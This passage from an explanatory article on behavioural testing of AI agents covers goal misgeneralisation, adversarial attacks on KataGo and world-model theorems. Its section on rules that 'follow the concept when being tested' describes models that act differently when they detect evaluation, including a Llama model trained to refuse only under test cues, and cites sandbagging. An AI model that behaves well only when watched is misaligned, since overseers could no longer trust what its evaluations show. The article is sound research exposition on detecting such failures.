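Their explanation is that an agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid. If it happens to rely on red, a yellow gem will attract it and a green line won't, but if it relies on green, a green line looks much like its original goal. On plain black backgrounds, roughly half the agents preferred a red line and half a green one. Their preference between these lines accounted for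 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so other factors also mattered.

Most people would not think to list "go to whatever shows up in the red channel" as a possible rule. A tester could have found it by offering the agent lines in each pure colour, but only after considering how the agent receives its images.

Some rules are also rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. A tester who picked 50 of those agents at random would have had about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

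### How the preferences form

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines how an agent's whole training history affects such preferences. The agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and a fixed shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Some trained on one object, and others trained on one and then another. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Some pairs included green objects or shapes that had never been goals.

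The agents were not trained how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. For 90 per cent of the other pairs, excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

In general, shape mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem suggested. But it depended on the object. An agent that trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent that trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. From all the agents' choices, Brown and Young estimated how strongly each feature drives learning:

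| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Black is also the colour of the maze walls, which may be why it was a poor guide to the goal. Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the kind usually used for images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that chose the yellow gem also had convolutional networks. The choice of objects and how clearly they show up in the image also seem to matter.

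Their account of how the preferences form resembles a theory of conditioning in animals. An object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises its value until it reaches a target, then stops, because the agent already pursues the goal well enough. Stronger features get more of the increase. If we ignore the effects that features have on one another, each feature of the goal gains

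(target − goal's current value) × feature's strength / total strength of the goal's features

Brown and Young's fitted target is about 1.43. Starting every feature at zero gives these values for four training histories:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

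In the third row, the agent already values red when it starts to train on the red cross, so the value of the red cross starts more than halfway to its target and the cross shape has less to gain. The agent ends up valuing crosses less than half as much as an agent trained only on the red cross does. It slightly prefers diamonds to crosses, although a cross was its most recent goal. In the real agents too, features from the first stage kept their value, a shared feature became stronger, and the new feature gained much less than usual.

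The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 88 per cent of clear cases, or 79 per cent by a measure that ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither object. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages much better than chance. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well overall, so order mattered less than it might appear from the table.

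A tester who knows an agent's training history can make a reasonable guess, before running any tests, at which wrong rule it may have learned. If the agent trained on a red cross, the tester should test it with a blue cross and a red diamond. But Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results make it risky to assume that another agent with the same history would make the same choices.

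### A villager under the leaves

The maze agents are small and train in very simple worlds, whereas VPT (Video PreTraining) is a network with 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft, a commercial game similar to Minetest. It learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then from reinforcement learning aimed at making a diamond pickaxe. It starts almost every game by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs, and it gets as far as an iron pickaxe about 80 per cent of the time.

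*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tests whether VPT recognises trees by unreliable cues, as image-recognition systems often do. The researchers first looked for villagers in brown clothes standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers but stopped after they ran away. The researchers then fenced a villager in with invisible blocks and put leaves and logs overhead. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. The researchers conclude that VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk.

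They acknowledge that the scene is contrived, but a tester could have arrived at it by listing what usually surrounds a trunk and varying each separately. The test scenes should include a bare trunk, leaves above something brown that isn't wood, and a fenced-in villager in the open. Without the scene in the open, an attack under the leaves might only mean that VPT hits any villager who can't get away.

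Each test would also need repeating, because VPT chooses its actions partly at random. It would pass a single trial with the villager 70 per cent of the time, but nine trials would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one killing.

Another of their experiments shows how misleading one trial can be. They gave VPT enough logs to make a crafting table, which it needs for its next step. On the first try, it picked up the logs in its inventory, dropped them and went to look for trees, as if it didn't know what the logs were for. The researchers needed more than 500 episodes to record this happening again, and in most of the other episodes VPT used the logs as a player would.

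### A hundred copies of one model

Even a thorough set of tests covers only the trained copy it is run on. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed how much copies can differ in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that the runs differed only in the starting weights of the small final part that gives the answer and in how training randomly grouped the examples.

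All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test. McCoy and colleagues then gave them sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though both contain the same words. Accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped like this ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. A copy that checked only for shared words, regardless of their order, would get all of these wrong.

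*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* summarises later work that found two groups among the copies. One group uses sentence structure with some success, while the other treats a sentence more or less as a bag of words. The ordinary test couldn't separate them because word overlap usually predicts the right answer there.

A tester can answer Ruiz's question about when an agent learned a concept by running the battery on saved copies from one training run, but the answer applies only to that agent. Another run with the same game and settings might reach the concept at a different time, or settle on a rival rule and never reach it. If the developers retrain the agent, the tester has to run the battery again.

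### Right answers from unintended rules

In the cases so far, researchers had to infer the rule from behaviour, but they can also ask a language model for one. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models the 480 ConceptARC grids and asked for the answer and the rule. They judged by hand whether each rule used the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit them.

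| Model | Correct answers, grids as numbers | Share of these with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |

People got 73 per cent right on their first attempt, and only about 7 per cent of their correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The 7 per cent figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave with correct answers.

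In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, the intended rule was to find the shape at the bottom of the stack. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This gave the right answer because a shape partly covered by others usually fills the smallest share. The rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids, so a perfect score on them wouldn't have exposed it. To expose it, the tester would need a new grid in which the bottom shape is mostly visible and another shape fills less of its rectangle.

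Other unintended rules relied on the numbers that stand for colours. In a puzzle about what is above and below, o3 looked for the cells with the largest colour number. Because the numbers are arbitrary, renumbering the colours would be a good invariance test. It would change the answer o3's rule gives without changing the concept. People saw pictures and couldn't have used such a rule, which probably explains part of the difference between people and the models. Beger and colleagues accept that people might also take shortcuts if they worked from numbers.

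A model may state a rule other than the one it used. The stated rules matched the models' answers in more than 90 per cent of the cases the researchers examined, but a model could also find the answer another way and then produce a matching rule. When the researchers ran 48 of the grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of the cases they could compare. A model may therefore use the intended concept on one attempt and a shortcut on the next.

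When the models received the grids as images, by contrast, they stated the intended rule more often than they answered correctly. o3 stated the rule for 40 per cent of the grids but answered only 29 per cent correctly, while Gemini stated it for 24 per cent and answered 6 per cent correctly. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so many of their failures came from misreading the image rather than from a wrong rule.

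### "Follow the concept when being tested"

One rival rule is to follow the concept when being tested and do something else otherwise. An agent with this rule passes every test it recognises as a test, however many aspects and instances of the concept the tests cover.

An agent can behave differently in tests than in ordinary situations without understanding what a test is. All the training levels in CoinRun had the coin on the right, so an agent that had learned only to go right would have passed a thousand more levels like them. Similarly, an agent's good behaviour may depend on some feature that all the tests share and ordinary situations often lack, such as a standard opening instruction.

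*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this formally. Suppose the tester observes a limited set of situations, the agent's behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with being tested, and two possible rules agree in all the observed situations but differ elsewhere. Each possible set of test results is then as probable under one rule as under the other, so no method of analysing the results can tell which rule the agent has. The theorem follows almost immediately from the third assumption, and it doesn't show how likely an agent is to have such a rule. It does explain why more tests of the same kind can't exclude such a rule, because each new test also contains the signal.

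In a simulated example from the paper, agents crossed bridges over lava. One agent always took a safe route, while the other took a risky shortcut if there were few guardrails. Every bridge in the tests had guardrails, and in 100,000 test episodes the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the first agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent.

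Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow a rule of this kind. It had to output a label meaning "refuse" after an opening instruction that signalled an evaluation, and one meaning "comply" after an instruction that signalled ordinary use. With the original instructions, it chose correctly for every new prompt. With reworded instructions, it was right only 16 per cent of the time. It gave neither label in two-thirds of cases, and chose "refuse" in 959 of the 960 cases where it gave one. It had learned the wording of the instructions rather than the general idea of being tested. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a rule deliberately, but not that the rule arises by accident.

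Santos-Grueiro cites earlier studies in which language models changed their behaviour in response to signs of an assessment, including by performing below their ability ("sandbagging"). A language model could therefore realistically learn a rule that depends on recognising tests. Ruiz's pickaxe agent seems much less likely to have learned such a rule, unless training rewarded it differently in situations that resemble the tests.

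The tester can weaken the rule by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between the two:

difference ≤ √(2I)

Here I is the information, measured in natural units (nats), that everything the agent observes gives about whether it is in a test. If tests and ordinary use look exactly alike to the agent, I is 0 and the agent must behave the same way in both. To guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points, I must be no more than 0.005, less than 1 per cent of the information the agent would need to be certain. When the agent can tell for certain, the formula sets no useful limit on the difference.

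Getting I that low would be difficult. Even when the OpenAI researchers replayed real conversations, their simulated environment differed from the real one, and a model could use such differences to tell which one it is in.

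## Searching for the cases an agent gets wrong

So far the tester has chosen the tests in advance, from a list or at random. The tester can instead use each result to choose the next test. If the agent is slightly more willing to stack one pair of pickaxes than another, the tester can try more pairs like the first, and may find a failure that random tests would take far longer to find.

### The search loop

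Suppose a test gives the agent two pickaxes of the same material, in the inventory or in a chest. Each pickaxe has one of 65,536 levels of wear, so with six materials there are about 52 billion cases. A search could work like this:

1. Propose a few varied cases.
2. Run each case 100 times.
3. Score each case by how often the agent tries to stack the pickaxes.
4. Keep the cases with the highest scores, change one thing about each, and go back to step 2.

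Here is how it might go with an imaginary agent:

| Round | Material | Wear | Container | Attempts to stack in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steel | New | Inventory | 0 |
| 1 | Bronze | New | Inventory | 3 |
| 2 | Bronze | New | Chest | 5 |
| 2 | Bronze | Half worn | Inventory | 8 |
| 3 | Bronze | Half worn | Chest | 31 |
| 4 | Bronze | Nearly broken | Chest | 90 |

The search works here because the agent gets gradually worse as the cases approach the one it handles worst. If it stacked pickaxes only at one exact combination of wear levels, every other case would score 0, and the search would do no better than guessing. The agent that works like a combination lock causes the same problem.

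The scoring rule also has to be right. For example, putting two worn pickaxes together in the crafting grid can be a sensible repair. If the tester added the crafting grid as a third container and still counted every such move as a failure, the search would quickly converge on these repairs. A scoring mistake affects a few results in a fixed battery of tests, but a search selects the cases where the mistake produces high scores.

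Another risk is that the search keeps only variations on the first weakness it finds. Quality-diversity methods reduce this risk by keeping the best case in each of many categories, such as each pairing of a material and a container. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses one such method, MADRID, to find situations in which game-playing agents fail. MADRID is fast because it requires no training.

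### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Another way to search for failures is to train a second agent, called an adversary, to find them. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is normally safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

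KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to beat it. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they did not use its internal parameters. Each adversary started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started with old, weak versions of KataGo so that the adversary had a chance of winning early on, and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

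The first adversary won by setting up positions in which KataGo passed too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game with it ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so the researchers trained a new adversary. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, while the adversary surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

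The ring attack also worked without the new passing rule, even when KataGo searched much further ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before a move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

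People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used the attack against several other leading programs.

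In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu, who created KataGo, says nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake, but he suspects they rely on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. For example, an eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare when KataGo plays itself, so training did little to teach it the exception.

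Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either flaw before. They wrote several simple attacks by hand, but none worked well against KataGo with the new passing rule. Someone testing only those attacks might have concluded that the program was sound.

### How the defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against this version, it won 47 per cent of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary still used a ring, in a slightly different way.

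Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one of these, they repeated attack and defence nine times, training KataGo against each new adversary in turn. For the other, they changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and some people suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can directly influence every other. They estimated that it played at the level of top human players when given enough search.

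None of the defences held up against adversaries trained specifically to beat them:

| Defence | Visits per move | Won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used rings. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. However, a separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, though only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defences made attacks harder but didn't teach the programs the general idea. People could defend against all the variations of the ring about equally easily.

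Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. Using 24 games recorded by Wang and colleagues, they estimated the attack's chance of success at 24 per cent against the mixed network and 70 per cent against a convolutional network with the same number of blocks. However, the recorded games can't show what an adversary trained against the mixed network would find.

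The KataGo project has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that uses KataGo to analyse players' games, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. That is encouraging, but it isn't a test of the ring attack. Wu says that extra training examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many unusual combinations to cover.

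In August 2026, the former world champion Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by copying the chaotic play of a very weak program. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, Ke said this can work even after giving the stronger program nine extra stones. The method he described resembles the ring attack, though he did not mention rings.

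### Tests written by language models

Scoring is easy in Go because the rules determine who won. A tester searching for failures in a program that converses with people has to produce realistic conversations and decide what the right response would have been. Researchers increasingly use language models to produce the conversations, and sometimes also to decide on the right response.

*AdaT²* (2026) generates tests for conversational agents, such as one that works for a bank. It looks for boundaries, such as a refund deadline, where a small change in the situation should change what the agent does. The system gives a language model a statement for the test to target, and may add an instruction for transforming the test. For the pickaxe agent, the statement might be "tools do not stack" and the instruction "make the items nearly broken".

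In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions made 11,466 possible pairs, but a run might try only 400 of them. The system therefore chooses pairs adaptively, picking a statement first and then an instruction to go with it.

Across four subject areas, 74 to 88 per cent of the generated tests were valid boundary tests. Because a failure may come from an invalid test, someone has to check it before blaming the agent. The transformed tests covered 13 to 46 boundaries that the plain ones missed, counting the two sides of a boundary separately. An agent may behave correctly on both sides of a new boundary, so these counts measure coverage rather than the number of faults found.

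*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a system that searches for questions language models get wrong and sorts the failures into types. An ambiguous question or a wrong answer key can look like a failure of the model, so the system is limited to questions whose answers it can verify, and it uses software tools to help write and check them. This makes the reported failures more likely to be real but narrows the search. Bad advice about a friendship, for example, would be hard to include because there is no answer key to check it against.

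In Minetest, a language model could write the scripts that set up each scene, and the game engine could determine whether two items should stack. The tester would then rely on the model for test scenes but not for the right answers. The tests would still be limited to the kinds of scene the model generates. Its scripts might vary the material and the container many times without ever changing the colour of an icon.

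### When a search finds nothing

A failure found by a search is solid evidence once the tester has checked it. Finding no failures is much harder to interpret, because the search may have missed the cases the agent gets wrong.

In three of the nine rounds of attack and defence, the new adversary did relatively badly against the version of KataGo it had trained to beat. But the adversary from the ninth round could beat all the earlier versions, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that the three weaker adversaries did badly because they had become stuck on poor strategies, not because KataGo had become more robust.

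Finding one weakness can also keep a search from finding others. Wang and colleagues' first search found the passing flaw, and they found the ring attack only after fixing that flaw and searching again. In a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, a post about the later defences, KataGo's developer suggests that each adversary probably finds one or two flaws somewhat arbitrarily and then concentrates on them, because once it is winning, training gives it little incentive to find the many others.

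The weakness a search finds can also depend on where the search starts. Tseng and colleagues started some of their adversaries from an early copy that had not yet learned the ring attack. One of these found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo plays as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this, and it can lose the game as a result. This adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. According to the developer, the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever version of the repetition rule is in force. The choice of version almost never matters in ordinary games, so a network's predictions can be right nearly all the time without taking it into account.

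To find out how much a search can detect, a tester could train several agents to make known mistakes, such as stacking bronze pickaxes in chests or stacking any tool that is nearly broken, and run the same search on each. If the search found nine out of ten of these faults, finding nothing in the agent being tested would be fairly good evidence that it had no faults of the same kind. It would be weak evidence about other kinds of fault, including those the tester hadn't thought of planting.

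### Training on the failures

Once a search has found failures, the obvious repair is to train the agent on them. The agent will then probably pass those tests, but it may have learned only how to handle those cases, not the concept.

Luz de Araujo and Roth measured this with the CheckList suites for three language tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and answering questions about a passage. They trained BERT models on a mix of ordinary examples and examples from a suite. To estimate the effect on behaviour that a suite does not cover, they held out from training either one function at a time, such as handling pronouns, or a whole class of functions.

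Their score combines the average pass rate on the suite with performance on ordinary examples, using a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. These are the scores out of 100 for the standard training method:

| Task | No training on the suite | Covered functions | Uncovered functions | Uncovered classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Same meaning | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
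| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

The tests of covered functions used new examples, so the models hadn't just memorised the answers. For reading comprehension, the combined scores imply that the pass rate on covered functions rose from about 56 per cent to about 98 per cent. The improvement did not extend to uncovered functions, where the pass rate was only about 54 per cent. The results for positive and negative texts were much better, so training on a suite can teach something general. A tester can't tell whether it has done so from the covered functions alone.

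Training a model on one pattern sometimes makes it worse at a related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" doesn't mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" A model trained on only one of these patterns may learn to give that pattern's answer, "same" or "different", whenever two names are swapped. It will then get the other pattern wrong.

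The most extreme failures came from models whose final stage of training used only examples from the suite. In reading comprehension, the share of exactly correct answers on ordinary questions fell from 85 per cent to 4 per cent. One model trained to judge texts saw only invariance and directional tests in that stage, many of which a model can pass by always giving the same answer. It called 95 per cent of ordinary film reviews negative, but less than 1 per cent of the suite's labelled examples. Mixing in ordinary examples prevented most of the damage, but Luz de Araujo and Roth still don't recommend training on behavioural tests with current methods.

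To test whether a repair worked, developers should therefore keep some kinds of failure out of the training. If the pickaxe agent stacks bronze tools, they could train it on bronze pickaxes in the inventory and save bronze shovels and chests for the test. They should also run a new search on the repaired agent, since the original adversary's results against KataGo did not show that a slightly different ring would still work.

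## When behaviour is enough to recover what an agent knows

The pessimistic results so far assume very little about the agent. A tester who knows that an agent achieves many different goals can infer much more from its choices. If a taxi driver reliably picks the faster of any two routes, the driver must have information about the streets, and someone who asked about enough pairs of routes could work out much of that information. Richens, Abel and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

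### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a). The agent can see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a set of estimates of these probabilities.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, in the next step or eventually. The tester can chain these goals into a sequence ("get to the gravel and dig it, then get a flint") and offer alternatives ("do this or that"). A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

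The agent must also be competent, which Richens and colleagues define with a regret bound. For every goal up to a maximum depth n, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 48 per cent of the time.

### Finding the point where the agent switches

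Suppose that digging gravel produces a flint with probability 0.3. The tester doesn't know this number and wants to recover it from the agent's choices:

1. Pick two first moves to serve as answers, such as a step to the left and a step to the right.
2. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can step left, then dig gravel ten times and get a flint at most k times. Or it can step right, then dig gravel ten times and get a flint more than k times.
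3. Record only the first step, because it commits the agent to one alternative.
4. Start with k at 0 and raise it until the agent switches from right to left.
5. Divide that value of k by the number of digs.

| k | Chance of at most k flints | Chance of more than k flints | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
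| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches at k = 3, so the estimate is 3/10, or 0.3. The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because the agent would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. More digs would narrow that range.

A less competent agent can switch in the wrong place. If δ is 0.5, the agent may choose the worse alternative whenever its chance is at least half that of the better one. This condition holds at k = 2 and k = 3 but not at k = 1 or k = 4. The agent can therefore switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate can be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

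Richens and colleagues prove that, for a true probability p, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each dig adds two sub-goals and the first step adds one, so ten digs need a depth of 21. For the flint, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | Half as successful as the best (δ = 0.5) | A tenth as successful (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
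| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on very long tasks must therefore still have accurate information about its environment, as long as it does at least that well on all of them. The limit on error is less useful for rare events. If digging gravel produced a diamond once in 1,000 digs, the limit for a perfect agent at a depth of 2,001 would be 0.001, as large as the probability itself. The agent could treat the diamond as impossible and still be within the limit.

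Agents that pursue only immediate goals may need no world model. Suppose two buttons open a door with the same probability, and the agent's goal is to have the door open after its next action. Either button is optimal whether that probability is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so an observer cannot infer the probability from the agent's choice. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can even narrow down the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals.

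They also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031.

Deeper goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, presumably because these agents had little accurate information to recover. Even the 0.031 may mostly reflect what the agents hadn't learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average, and a probability estimated from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

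All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the error. The average error still fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate expected from the theorem, so the procedure may work outside the conditions of the proof. However, these agents planned with an explicit world model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment doesn't show how well the procedure would work on a network trained without one.

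### Simpler choices and agents that act at random

Goals such as "at most 3 flints in 10 digs" are complicated because they allow many different orders of success and failure. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that choices between two simple sequences are enough. The tester could have the agent choose between getting a flint on one dig and getting none on several digs in a row. The chance of a flint on one dig is 30 per cent, the chance of none in three digs is 34 per cent, and the chance of none in four digs is 24 per cent. A perfect agent therefore prefers three empty digs to one flint, but prefers one flint to four empty digs. These two choices alone show that the chance of a flint on one dig is between 28 and 32 per cent.

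Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that choose partly at random, but only if δ is less than 0.5. Exactly one of the two alternatives in each question will succeed, so an agent that picks one by tossing a coin, and then carries it out perfectly, succeeds half the time. That is at least half as often as the best possible agent, so the coin-tosser meets the bound for δ = 0.5 even though its choices reveal nothing about what it knows.

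### Competence has to include the case in question

Stacking is an easy case for the procedure. The state is "two bronze pickaxes in separate slots", the action is to put one on the other, and the outcome is a stack. The true probability of that outcome is 0, so one question is enough. The agent's goal is to either step left and then fail when it tries to stack the pickaxes, or step right and then succeed. An agent that steps right can't achieve this goal, so it violates every regret bound with δ below 1.

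The theorem guarantees the right answer only for an agent that is already competent at goals about bronze pickaxes. The proof requires competence at a few goals for each combination of state, action and outcome, not at every possible goal. An agent might be excellent with steel pickaxes and break the bound the first time a goal involves bronze. If the tester's list of states omits bronze pickaxes, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

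Establishing competence therefore brings back the coverage problem. If competence with one tool doesn't guarantee competence with another, the tester needs to check all 24 tools, or 24,576 cases if each tool is checked in every combination of the ten circumstances. The tester could check by watching the agent pursue its goals, but a tester who watched it dig gravel 1,000 times could estimate how often gravel yields flint by counting the flints.

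The procedure also takes many questions. It recovers one probability at a time, and an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 of them. With 100 attempts, a search that halves the range of k each time needs about seven questions per probability, or about 14,000 in total. If each of the 24,576 cases were a state with ten possible actions, the procedure would have to recover about six billion probabilities.

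If we don't assume the agent is competent, its answers may reflect something other than what it knows. For example, an agent that always steps left, whatever its goal, would seem to know that bronze pickaxes never stack. Swapping the two first steps would reveal this. The more basic problem with Ruiz's agent is that it learned from a fixed reward and has no way to receive a goal from the tester.

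That agent also doesn't see the whole state of the game, since its image doesn't show what is inside a closed chest. Cifuentes extends the theorem to partly hidden environments, but only for goals about the true state, which the agent might achieve without knowing it. If goals concern only what the agent observes, a perfect agent may not need to know the hidden facts. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, the best behaviour doesn't depend on the probabilities.

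### Recovering beliefs that may be wrong

The tester usually wants to know what the agent believes, including its mistakes. A commenter on Ruiz's 2019 post suggested defining the agent's beliefs as whatever beliefs about the environment, if true, would make its behaviour meet a strong regret bound. For example, an agent that tries to stack bronze pickaxes to free a slot does badly under the real rules, but would do well if bronze tools could stack. The commenter warned that this definition could leave a lot of ambiguity.

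Richens and colleagues describe a version of their theorem in which the agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model, and the same procedure recovers that model with the same limit on the error. Testing an agent on deep goals therefore removes much of the ambiguity, though all of it can remain if the goals are immediate. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model and acts on it fairly consistently. Otherwise, the tester may mistake bad planning for a false belief.

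Knowing an agent's beliefs about one environment may also not be enough to predict what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent and derive bounds on its behaviour in new environments. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on what can be predicted from behavioural data alone.

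### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A high score on an ordinary test doesn't establish the broad competence these theorems require. Vafa, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) using transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions gave the ride's origin and destination, then its turns, such as "north" or "south-west". The model learned to predict the next turn without being given a map.

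Some models trained on the shortest routes, some on slight variations on these, and others on random walks. Almost all of their predicted turns were legal. When the model trained on the shortest routes generated routes between new pairs of places, 97 per cent were the shortest possible.

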